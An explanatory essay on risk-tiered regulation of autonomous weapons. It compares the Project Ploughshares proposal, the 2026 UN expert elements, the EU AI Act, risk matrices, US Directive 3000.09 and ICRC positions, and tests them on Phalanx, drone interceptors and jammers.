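# Human control of moderate- and low-risk autonomous weapons: required transparency or voluntary best practice

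## A proposal to match rules to a weapon's risk

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without intervention by a human operator. Engaging a target means applying force to it, usually by firing at it or exploding near it. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 and still disagree about how to regulate them. Some proposals match the rules to the risk, with strict rules for the weapons most likely to harm civilians and lighter rules for the rest.

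Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, proposed matching rules to a weapon's risk in its *Submission on autonomous weapons systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024). Moderate-risk weapons would have to be transparent in how they function, while voluntary best practice would be enough for low-risk ones. Human control over both "must be clear". The proposal is only a few sentences long and rests on many assumptions about the weapons, the law that already binds their users and the forum where states argue over new rules.

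### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The nearest thing to an agreed definition is in a set of provisions for a possible international instrument (the 2026 elements), which a UN group of government experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. Aurel Sari quotes the main sentence of the elements' paragraph 25 in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international-law blog EJIL: Talk! The sentence covers any combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", where no human operating the system intervenes.

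Hours before the adoption, the group's chair explained how to read the definition, as recorded in the United Nations transcript. Whether a system is covered depends on what it can do, regardless of its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered wordings of that sort and did not adopt them. The chair also distinguished between commanders choosing a particular enemy formation themselves and commanders giving the system a class of targets and letting it determine which members to strike. A weapon that selects targets itself within a class is still covered by the definition.

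The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, describes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) how autonomous weapons work. After activation, sensors measure features of the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or a radar return. The system compares the measurements with a target profile, the set of sensed characteristics that it treats as a target, and strikes if they match. This does not require artificial intelligence. By this account, a landmine that explodes under a certain weight is a rudimentary autonomous weapon, but a missile that steers itself towards a target a person has already chosen is not, because only its steering is autonomous.

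Many navies have for decades used Phalanx, an autonomous, rapid-fire 20-millimetre gun mounted on a warship's deck as its last defence against anti-ship missiles. According to the US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, it automatically performs tasks usually divided among separate systems: search, detection, threat evaluation, tracking, firing, checking whether the target is destroyed, and ceasing fire. The US Navy tested it at sea in 1977, began production in 1978 and first installed it on a ship in 1980. The current version has an extra electro-optical sensor, which lets crews also use the gun against small fast boats, helicopters and drones. Although its main purpose is to shoot down missiles, Phalanx can therefore also kill people in boats and aircraft, and on the chair's reading that capability seems enough to bring it within paragraph 25.

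Phalanx is fairly typical of present practice. According to the ICRC, armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and humans who can intervene supervise nearly all of them. Mines are the obvious exception. The ICRC also says these limits are loosening as militaries invest in swarms and in loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find a target to dive into. A single definition therefore covers both a ship's gun from the 1970s and a drone that searches for vehicles near a town. This range is the best reason to grade the rules by risk, since a rule strict enough for the drone may be pointless for the gun.

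The outer limit of the definition is less settled than the consensus suggests. In December 2025 the experts' draft, *Rolling text* (2025), still used the phrase "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. The chair held that the later phrase, "operating together", means the same, but Sari doubts it. In a military network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third device may fire, and the devices in these roles can change from one engagement to the next. If being able to contribute is enough, a sensor that nobody thinks of as a weapon could count as part of one. Assigning a risk to a weapon therefore requires first defining which components belong to it.

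### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs every attack, including attacks with autonomous weapons. Three of its duties matter most here.

The duty of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. They also may not attack fighters who are wounded or surrendering. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A tank meets this test by its nature, but a hotel meets it only while, for example, troops are sleeping there.

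Under the rule of proportionality, commanders may not launch an otherwise lawful attack if the civilian harm they should expect is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. This comparison depends on what the commander could reasonably foresee before the attack, and it is hard to reduce to a formula.

The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful.

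With a rifle or a guided bomb, someone makes these judgements about a particular target at a particular time. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will set it off, or exactly when and where, so the ICRC holds that the user must judge, when activating it, every strike it might make across the whole area and period in which it is active. The difficulty depends on the target profile. A weapon that responds to the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to mistake a merchant ship for one, but a weapon that responds to the kind of utility truck that enemy soldiers have borrowed may well hit the same kind of truck full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC concludes that users can make the required judgement only under strict limits on targets, area and duration, and that states should write those limits into a treaty. Russia disagrees. At a meeting in September 2026 to prepare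 the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate agreed that IHL applies in full but saw no convincing argument for further restrictions.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts this weapons review itself. The ICRC says that reviewers can do this properly only if they can understand and predict how the weapon will behave, and that they must repeat the review if a modification, including one made through machine learning, changes how the weapon selects or engages targets. It considers reviews essential but not a substitute for agreed international limits.

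### Binding rules, voluntary ones and the consensus problem

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2016 its parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts that produced the 2026 elements, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Both the parties and the group decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

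The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties that had declared by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. That is just over half of the convention's 128 parties, but under the consensus rule a single objection can block negotiations. The rule also affected the text. The experts' mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty or something weaker. In November 2026 the parties still could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

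The two options they could not decide between differ in legal consequence. A state that breaches a binding rule violates international law, and other states may hold it responsible. A voluntary best practice is recommended conduct that a state may decline without breaking the law. This difference alone does not determine which option changes behaviour, because a voluntary practice can be more demanding than a binding rule, and states sometimes follow voluntary practices while breaking binding rules.

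The wording doesn't always show which measures are legal duties and which are voluntary. Several paragraphs of the 2026 elements contain the word "must". Before joining the consensus, Turkey said that it read those paragraphs as reflecting duties each state already has and that the elements create no new ones, according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, added that each state would carry out weapons reviews in accordance with its own obligations. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had pointed out to the experts that reviews are already a legal duty under Article 36, and had asked them to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" from the start of the same part of the draft. The phrase made the measures that follow read as extras, and the coalition hoped that removing it would allow them to become the basis for legal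 rules.

### The four categories

Project Ploughshares wants a legally binding instrument, and its scheme describes what that should contain. An early version appeared in *Unacceptable risk and autonomous weapons* (2021), an article in the institute's magazine, The Ploughshares Monitor. The article presented grading by risk as a way to handle technology with both civilian and military uses, and cited as a precedent the European Commission's proposal for rules on artificial intelligence, which later became the EU's AI Act. The 2024 submission keeps the four categories but changes some of the rules attached to them.

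| Category | Which weapons | Rule in 2021 | Rule in 2024 | Human control in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Anti-personnel weapons; in 2021 also weapons without meaningful human control; in 2024 also autonomy in weapons of mass destruction | Ban | Ban | Does not arise |
| High risk | Weapons that affect the health and safety of civilians | Regulation, with human control over selecting and engaging targets | Restrictions, not spelled out | "Demonstrable", in time and space |
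| Moderate risk | Not described | Regulation to ensure transparency of functioning | The same | "Clear" |
| Low risk | Not described | No international regulation | Voluntary best practices possible | "Clear" |

The ban on anti-personnel weapons is the most ambitious part of the proposal. The ICRC also calls for such a ban, and complained in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the experts' draft report of July 2026 contained no prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people directly.

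The high-risk category is broad enough to include "less lethal" systems that can immobilise people, or whose knock-on effects reach civilians and the environment. A device that could only stun would belong in this category, the proposal's second strictest, even though it would fall outside paragraph 25 of the 2026 elements, which includes a condition about loss of life. Project Ploughshares treats software that only suggests targets to a human separately, and would subject the resulting targeting decisions to an evaluation of accountability.

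In the 2021 text, low-risk weapons flatly "would not require international regulation at all". The 2024 wording is more tentative: such systems "could involve voluntary best practices". The change appears small, since states would remain free to decline these practices. The submission also notes that states have other forums for exchanging best practices, so the voluntary part might never appear in the new instrument.

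The larger change concerns human control. The 2021 article required human control in its discussion of high-risk technologies and proposed banning weapons that lack meaningful control. The 2024 submission sets a control requirement for each category and adds that states should prohibit any system that cannot meet its category's requirement. Even a low-risk weapon would therefore face one severe binding rule. A system that threatens hardly anybody could be banned because human control over it is unclear. Only measures beyond that rule would be voluntary.

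### What the scheme leaves open

Project Ploughshares writes that states should develop the risk categories, but this leaves open who decides which category a given weapon belongs in. If the state that fields the weapon decides, as it does in a weapons review, it has an obvious interest in rating the risk low. A fixed list in the treaty would avoid this problem but would soon be out of date, and the institute wants an instrument that can keep up with new technology. Categories based on harm to civilians may also suit particular uses of a weapon better than the weapon itself, because the same gun poses a different risk in a crowded harbour than on the open sea.

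The proposal does not define "clear" either. It is evidently a weaker standard than "demonstrable human control in time and space", since otherwise there would be no need for two standards, but the proposal does not say how much weaker. Control might be clear if the operator knows that stopping the weapon is up to her, if written orders name the person responsible, or if an outsider could look at the arrangement and see who is in charge. One of these conditions can hold without the others. For example, orders may name an officer who has no practical means of stopping the weapon. Since weapons that fail the standard would be prohibited, states would have a strong motive to choose the weakest plausible reading.

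A transparency requirement also needs a defined audience. A weapon's operator, the lawyers who review it, other governments and the public would each need different information about how it functions. The ICRC holds that existing law forbids anyone to use an autonomous weapon whose effects they cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. If that is right, users of low-risk weapons already need this understanding too, and a transparency rule for moderate-risk weapons adds little unless it informs someone other than the user. Governments are likely to resist wider disclosure. Turkey's statement in the United Nations transcript includes the condition that nobody should read the experts' report as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data.

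## How proposals and policies sort weapons by risk

Risk analysts usually define a risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, as does the EU's AI Act. By this definition, a weapon that often dents fishing boats could pose a similar risk to one that very rarely sinks a ferry. A risk tier is a class of weapons that pose roughly the same level of risk and fall under the same rules. A tier threshold is the level of risk at which stricter rules start to apply.

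To place a threshold, states have to estimate how much risk a weapon poses, which is partly a technical matter. They also have to choose how much risk they will tolerate under each set of rules, which testing can't settle. Two governments with the same test results could still disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a civilian truck is acceptable. Project Ploughshares leaves both tasks to states. Other schemes attempt at least one of them, though most sort weapons by features that are easier to check than a numerical estimate of risk, such as whether a weapon fires at people or at objects.

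### The EU AI Act

Project Ploughshares cited the draft of this Act as a precedent when it first proposed its tiers in 2021. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, list the Act's four levels as minimal, limited, high and unacceptable risk. The Act bans practices at the unacceptable level, including some kinds of social scoring. Companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Limited-risk systems fall under the transparency duties of Article 50. The Act imposes hardly any duties on minimal-risk systems, but Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct for them.

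The EU AI Act, like the Ploughshares scheme, has transparency in the second-lowest tier and voluntary practice in the lowest, but Article 50 of the Act requires a different kind of transparency. As adopted in 2024, it requires suppliers of chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Suppliers of image generators must mark the output as artificial, and anyone who uses an emotion-recognition system must tell the people exposed to it. These notices are mostly for the people who encounter the systems, and they do not explain how a system reaches its results or where it fails.

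The people exposed to a weapon are enemy forces and any civilians nearby. Perhaps the closest military equivalent of an Article 50 notice is the warning sign at the edge of a minefield, which helps civilians but gives an operator or another government no information about how the mines work.

Article 13 comes closer to transparency of functioning, which means telling a stated audience how a weapon finds and engages targets and where it fails. It requires suppliers to give the organisations that use a system instructions covering its accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. But Article 13 and Article 14, which covers human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems. For lower-risk systems, suppliers may voluntarily adopt oversight, among other requirements, under an Article 95 code. Project Ploughshares borrows the outline of the European scheme but requires human control in every tier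 it would permit, so it demands considerably more of systems in the lower tiers.

The EU did not intend its risk levels for weapons either. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the preamble, public international law is the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. Blanchard and colleagues think the Act could still affect weapons indirectly, because much of the technology also has civilian uses. A manufacturer might buy a component that already meets the Act's standards, but the finished weapon would have no risk level under the Act.

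### A risk matrix for weapons

Blanchard and colleagues propose a method designed for weapons. They start from a framework that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, uses to describe climate risks. They divide the sources of risk into four categories.

Hazard covers the features of a weapon that could cause harm, namely its autonomy, target recognition, payload, range and how long it stays active. A weapon that carries cluster munitions is more hazardous than one with a small blast radius. Exposure covers the people and things within reach, including power plants, groundwater and soldiers who are not operating the weapon. Vulnerability covers what makes them easier to harm, such as a disability that keeps someone from leaving the area. Response covers measures that reduce the risk, including remote deactivation, limits on operating time and outside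 audits.

These factors can interact, as when a single malfunction sets off a series of unintended strikes. Blanchard and colleagues also count risks from outside the weapon, such as political pressure to field it before adequate testing. They see a risk in regulation too, because an overly strict rule could block a weapon that would have spared civilians.

Assessors then combine severity and likelihood in a matrix. In the illustrative matrix below, the result is negligible, low, high or extreme risk.

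| Severity of harm | Likelihood 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

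Blanchard and colleagues compare these four results to the four levels of the AI Act. If the comparison holds, "low" in the matrix corresponds to "limited" in the Act and "moderate" in the Ploughshares scheme, so a state that calls its weapon low-risk may mean different things depending on which scale it uses.

A small disagreement about probability can also greatly change a weapon's rating in the matrix. In the row for serious harm, raising the estimate from just under 0.2 to just over it moves a weapon directly from negligible to high risk. The period that assessors consider matters even more. Suppose a weapon has a 1% chance of causing major harm each time it fires. Counted per shot, that chance belongs in the first column, and the risk is low. Over 100 independent shots, the chance of at least one such harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the risk is extreme. A threshold therefore means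 little until states specify whether it applies to a shot, a mission or the weapon's whole service life.

Good probability estimates will often be hard to get, particularly for new weapons. Blanchard and colleagues borrow a correction from the risk researcher Terje Aven, who adjusts a probability according to the strength of the knowledge behind it. In their example, assessors have weak evidence for putting the chance of a targeting error in the lowest band, and strong evidence for putting the chance of an enemy attack on the software one band higher. They might then treat the two risks as equal. For serious harm, moving up one band in the matrix would turn a negligible risk into a high one. This seems a sensible way to treat a weapon that has had little testing, and it gives a state that wants a lower rating a reason to produce evidence. Assessors would still have to judge what counts as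 weak evidence, and Blanchard and colleagues concede that different regulators may rate comparable weapons differently.

The remaining step is to decide which risks to tolerate. For this they suggest a formula by the legal philosopher Robert Alexy for weighing two principles that conflict:

W = (I × Wₓ) / (C × Wᵧ)

In this formula, I is how much a weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, and C is how much the interest the weapon serves, such as national security, matters in the particular situation. Wₓ and Wᵧ are the weights the community gives to the principle and the interest in the abstract. A high result favours protecting the principle, so the community should tolerate little risk from that weapon. The resulting rules could range from a complete ban to voluntary codes of conduct.

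Blanchard and colleagues put no numbers into the formula because they think any choice would look arbitrary while states have no agreed basis for one. In a hypothetical case, the two abstract weights are equal and the interference is 4. A state that finds the weapon merely convenient might set C at 2, which gives a result of 2, while a state under nightly missile attack might set C at 16, which gives a quarter. The formula usefully makes their disagreement explicit but does not resolve it.

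### The five-level hierarchy

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, also considers the European levels a poor fit for armed forces. In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, published on the law blog Opinio Juris in 2024, he proposes a five-level hierarchy. It builds on a model by R. S. Panwar, a retired Indian general. People with military, diplomatic, intelligence and legal backgrounds refined that model in unofficial talks between countries.

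Assessors first ask whether a system that uses AI is a weapon or only supports decisions. Level 1 contains weapons so dangerous that the overwhelming majority of states think nobody should use them, or perhaps even develop them. Shanahan's main example is AI that replaces human judgement in launching a nuclear weapon. Lethal autonomous weapons that keep learning after activation might also belong here, if they could choose targets unpredictably and humans had no way to intervene. Level 2 covers high-risk weapons and level 3 covers medium-risk ones. Level 4 includes software that helps to plan attacks, and level 5 includes personnel and finance software.

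Shanahan's scheme requires testing at every level. High-risk weapons also need stricter safeguards than medium-risk ones, although Shanahan does not specify which. Unlike the Ploughshares scheme, Shanahan's puts no weapon below medium risk. Even purely defensive autonomous systems would normally be medium-risk, and the two lower levels are for software that is not a weapon. If Shanahan is right, the Ploughshares tier for low-risk weapons could be empty.

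To choose between high and medium risk, assessors consider how predictable, reliable, explainable, transparent and autonomous the weapon is, whether it acts alone or as part of a network or swarm, whether it is lethal, whether its purpose is offensive or defensive, and whether its effects are reversible. They also consider urgency and what would be lost by not using the weapon. Shanahan gives no weights for these criteria. An experienced review board could probably use this list, but two boards could easily reach different results, and an outsider would have trouble showing that either was wrong.

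In *A Coordinated Tier System for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sharma, Kasa and colleagues urge the G7 countries to adopt a simpler system of standard tiers based on levels of autonomy. This would make weapons easier to classify, but autonomy is a rough guide to risk. A fully autonomous gun on the open sea may endanger fewer civilians than a missile that an operator aims into a town.

Shanahan considers a more transparent weapon less risky, and Blanchard and colleagues list transparency requirements among the responses that reduce risk. This creates a difficulty for Project Ploughshares, which requires transparency for weapons rated moderate-risk. If reviewers rate a weapon with its transparency measures already in place, it might drop into the low-risk tier, where those measures are no longer compulsory. Its owner could then abandon them, and the risk would rise again. To avoid this, reviewers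 would have to rate each weapon as it would be without the measures its tier requires.

### The exemptions in US policy

Since 2012, the United States has sorted its own weapons under Directive 3000.09, whose current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive divides autonomous weapons into those that need approval from senior officials and those that do not, without using numbered tiers.

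Where the directive requires senior approval, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development begins. A second approval is required before the armed forces field the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. Among other things, the officials verify that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also verify that the weapon can complete its engagements within the intended time and area and that, if it can't, it will stop or ask the operator for further input. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the operating environment requires a new review.

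Four classes of weapon skip this process:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) to defend staffed installations or crewed platforms against attacks that are very fast or overwhelming in number;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
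- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, for instance by jamming it.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive distinguishes a specific group of targets from a general class, much as the chair of the UN experts did in September 2026. The other three classes are effectively a lower tier, although they are not called one.

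The criteria for this tier are proxies for risk. All three classes target objects, and two also require human supervision and a defensive purpose. Speed also matters when the weapon protects a crew, because an incoming missile may leave no time to ask for permission. The directive drops the condition of a fast or overwhelming attack when the weapon protects an uncrewed vehicle, even though no crew's life is at stake. None of the exemptions depends on how many civilians are nearby, so a supervised defensive weapon is exempt from senior review in a busy port as well as in mid-ocean.

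Exempt weapons are still subject to many rules. They go through testing and legal review, and their technologies and data sources must be transparent to "relevant personnel". Officials must document why a weapon qualifies for its exemption before development and again before fielding. Commanders need specific approval to use it outside the exempt purposes. The lighter tier in this system spares a weapon an extra layer of review but little else, and the remaining rules are mandatory rather than voluntary best practice.

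All these duties, however, are departmental policy, which the department can rewrite. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive excludes mines, which the ICRC regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons and which have harmed a great many civilians.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons was last updated in January 2023, according to a March 2026 report by the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July. No new version appears to have come out by early December, though the department could have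 adopted one without publishing it.

The order could widen or narrow the exemptions. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid deployment of AI, which might mean fewer reviews. It also directs them to make sure AI systems are controllable, meaning people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action.

The scope of the directive may also change. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that the definition should cover the software that assigns targets to many drones as well as the drones themselves, because they think the decision to strike will increasingly be made there. Their proposal fits the wording of the definition, which depends on what a system can do once someone has activated it. But it would make the exemptions harder to apply, because the same software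 could direct both a ship's defences and an attack, and so would have no single purpose by which to sort it.

Congress may write one part of the policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require the department to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase taken from the directive. If the bill passes with this section intact, the department could no longer drop the standard by revising its own policy, but it would still have considerable freedom to decide what "appropriate" means.

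### Lines drawn by target and predictability

The ICRC and many states instead take a two-tier approach. Bruun (2024), in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, uses the term to mean that states would prohibit some types and uses of autonomous weapons and place limits and requirements on all the others. Bruun, a researcher at the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, notes that several arms treaties already have this structure, including three of the CCW's protocols. States have not agreed on one version for autonomous weapons. One proposal separates "fully" from "partially" autonomous weapons, and another separates rules on development from rules on use.

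The British organisation Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty provision on weapons reviews, published an early outline in a 2019 policy note. It proposed banning weapons that use sensors to identify people as targets, and weapons too complex for anyone to control meaningfully. A weapon might be too complex if machine learning has built its target profile so that commanders do not know which characteristics will trigger it, or if the profile can change during use without a commander's approval.

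Users of every other autonomous weapon would have to understand what might set it off besides the intended targets, and to limit the area and duration of its use enough to allow a proper legal judgement. Article 36 exempts no weapon from these obligations and so leaves no room for a voluntary tier. Its reason is that every such weapon leaves its user unsure where and when it will strike, and relies on a target profile that is only a proxy for the intended target. These uncertainties may be slight for a naval gun, but they do not disappear.

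The ICRC would also distinguish objects that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, from those that become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location. In its August 2026 paper for the UN experts, the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. An autonomous weapon set to strike the bus may do so after the soldiers have left, whereas a tank remains a military objective. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, and it also proposes a ban on using them to target people.

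This is also an argument from risk, since the ICRC says the likelihood of striking a protected object is significantly lower when the target is military by nature. But the treaty's drafters would assess that risk once, for everyone, and users would only have to check the target list. A state would find it much harder to justify classifying a passenger bus as a warship than to justify lowering an estimated likelihood from 0.25 to 0.19.

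Simple dividing lines also produce errors. A tank parked outside a hospital is a military objective by nature, but a strike on it could kill dozens of patients, so the ICRC's proposal needs its further limits on where and for how long people may use a weapon. A remote bridge that only army convoys cross is a military objective only by use or location, so it would be off limits to autonomous weapons even if no civilian lived within miles of it.

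Predictability, which the ICRC also requires, is a less convenient dividing line than target type. Blanchard and colleagues object that it is a matter of degree, so somebody has to decide how much is enough. This seems right, and states would have to agree on that threshold even if the rule looked absolute, much as they would have to agree on a threshold between risk tiers. Blanchard and colleagues also think an unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if it could do only negligible harm. This is less persuasive, because if a weapon's behaviour is hard to predict, its users need some other firm reason to believe the harm will stay negligible, such as a very small payload.

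### Whether states could agree on a tolerable risk

Graded schemes work best where somebody has the authority to set the thresholds. The EU has a legislature and the Pentagon has a chain of command, but states collectively have neither. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that a risk threshold is supposed to reflect what a community will accept, and that the relevant community is much harder to define for the world than for a country.

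They propose setting the thresholds in a forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations, starting from values its members already share. They suggest taking these values from IHL and from just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how it is right to fight. Both contain principles of distinction, proportionality, necessity and precaution. The forum would assess how far a weapon interferes with those principles and weigh that against the military benefit.

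This is a reasonable starting point, since practically every government says it accepts these principles. But states disagree about the weights in Alexy's formula, and agreeing on principles does not settle those weights. States may also count different harms. Project Ploughshares defines its high-risk tier by harm to civilians, while US commanders, according to Shanahan, also consider "risk to force", which includes the danger to their own troops if they do not use a weapon. Someone would also have to decide who sits in the forum and how it reaches decisions, which again raises the question of which community it represents.

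In January 2024 SIPRI brought 22 experts to Stockholm, including military lawyers and policy advisers from governments on six continents. It asked them which limits should apply to two hypothetical loitering munitions, one that attacks armoured vehicles and one that attacks people. The participants agreed that users must comply with IHL and answer for violations. But Bruun reports that they disagreed widely about which limits follow from these principles, especially on permissible targets, environments of use and certain ways of processing data. Some interpreted the law differently, and others relied on ethical concerns that they rarely explained in depth.

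The experts were a small invited group who could not commit their governments to anything, so their views are weak evidence of what states would accept in a negotiation. Still, official delegates acting on government instructions would probably have found agreement harder. The experts did seem to agree that humans should make targeting decisions and that states should prohibit or restrict weapons whose users cannot exercise that agency. Bruun suggests building both tiers around human agency, defined as the ability to reasonably anticipate and control what a weapon does. For the Ploughshares scheme, this is slight evidence that states might accept a common requirement of human control more readily than a common scale of risk.

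Fixed limits have the same problem, even when they require no calculation. Successive drafts by the UN experts in 2025 restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, but the July 2026 draft, which needed everyone's consent, dropped the restriction. The ICRC regretted the change.

Shanahan expects states to use the five levels mainly for voluntary self-regulation, and hopes they might eventually agree on a shared vocabulary and method for assessing risk. Each state could then keep its own thresholds. This is probably the easiest version to achieve, but a binding rule for only one tier could then apply unevenly. Two states could buy the same weapon, assess it by the same method and rate it differently, and only the state that rated it moderate-risk would have to be transparent about how it functions.

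## Testing the risk tiers on actual weapons

Two states that rate the same weapon differently may both be applying the tiers correctly, because much of the risk depends on where and how they use it. Three kinds of defensive system show the problem: a ship's close-in gun, an interceptor that shoots down drones over a base, and a system that jams or nets its target. Their makers design them mainly to stop missiles and drones, so one would expect them to fall in the moderate- and low-risk tiers.

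### A ship's close-in gun

Phalanx, a gun that many navies use as a last defence against missiles, has two radars. One searches the area around the ship, and a computer picks out approaching objects whose speed and course make them a threat. The other tracks the chosen object while the gun fires up to 75 rounds a second. It also tracks the bullets, so the computer can correct the aim until they hit the target. In automatic mode, the crew can stop the gun but does not have to approve each target. Sari (2026), a working paper on how autonomous weapons select targets, lists the Dutch Goalkeeper and the land-based German MANTIS as similar systems.

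The target profile therefore consists mostly of speed and direction. This is crude, but it works well on the open sea, where hardly anything civilian flies at a ship as fast as a missile does. A missile also has no crew. If the navy restricts the gun to missiles and keeps it far from shore, the gun is fairly clearly neither prohibited nor high-risk under the Project Ploughshares scheme. But the scheme does not describe the moderate and low tiers, so it is unclear whether the navy must be transparent about how the gun functions or may follow voluntary best practice.

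Phalanx probably isn't an anti-personnel weapon, even though it can also hit boats and helicopters with people in them. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and weapons whose target profile otherwise represents people. A profile of a fast boat represents an object, even though a hit would kill the crew. In a busy strait, however, the boat might belong to fishermen or smugglers, and the gun would then fit the Ploughshares description of a high-risk weapon, one that affects the health and safety of civilians.

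Some accidents at sea involve only military personnel. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American attack aircraft that was towing a practice target during an exercise. Both crew members ejected and survived. A scheme that counts only civilian harm would not change the gun's rating after this accident, although a navy would want to know what went wrong.

### An interceptor over a base

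A typical system for defending a base against drones uses radar, cameras, and sensors that pick up radio signals. Software compares the measurements with those of known drones, birds and aircraft. If it classifies an object as a hostile drone, the system launches an interceptor, which flies towards where it is predicted to meet the drone and steers itself over the last stretch. Some interceptors ram the drone, and others, such as the American Coyote, can explode close to it.

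An operator confirms each target in many of these systems, but they may still count as autonomous weapons because the definition depends on what a system can do. A system with an automatic mode seems to be covered even when its owner keeps that mode switched off.

The interceptor looks safer than a gun that can hit boats because its target has nobody on board, but telling a military drone from a civilian one is harder than recognising a missile. Soldiers in recent wars have attached explosives to commercial quadcopters like those farmers and photographers fly. Such a drone is arguably a military objective only because of its use, like the bus that carries soldiers for a day. The ICRC's proposed restriction to targets that are military by nature might therefore rule out some of the drones that a base most needs to stop.

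Over an empty desert, a mistake by the interceptor might destroy a surveyor's camera. Over a town, wreckage from either aircraft could kill someone, as could the explosives on a hostile drone, even if the interceptor hit the right target. Project Ploughshares would presumably call the system high-risk over the town and put it in a lower tier over the desert. Even when the location is known, the phrase "impacts the health and safety of civilians" is open to interpretation. If it means that harm is possible, practically every weapon is high-risk and the lower tiers are nearly empty. If it means that harm is likely, states need a threshold for likelihood, which the scheme does not contain.

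### Jammers and nets

A jammer finds a drone by detecting its radio link, or gets its position from a radar. It then transmits noise on the frequencies that the drone uses for control or satellite navigation. Depending on its programming, the drone may hover, land, fly home or crash. The jammer's owner often can't know which, so even someone who fully understood the jammer couldn't be sure where an armed drone would come down. A net's effect is easier to understand. The American DroneHunter, for example, is a drone that tracks an intruding drone with a small radar, fires a net over it and can tow it away.

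The experts argued until the last days of their session about whether the definition should cover systems like these at all. On 3 September the draft referred to engaging a target "with force", and Greece preferred "lethal force", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting. A speaker from Nottingham University objected that something can count as a weapon under IHL without using force. The text the group adopted the next day refers to loss of life instead. That definition would normally exclude a net that can only catch small drones, but it might include a jammer that could bring down a crewed helicopter, even if its owner meant to use it only against drones.

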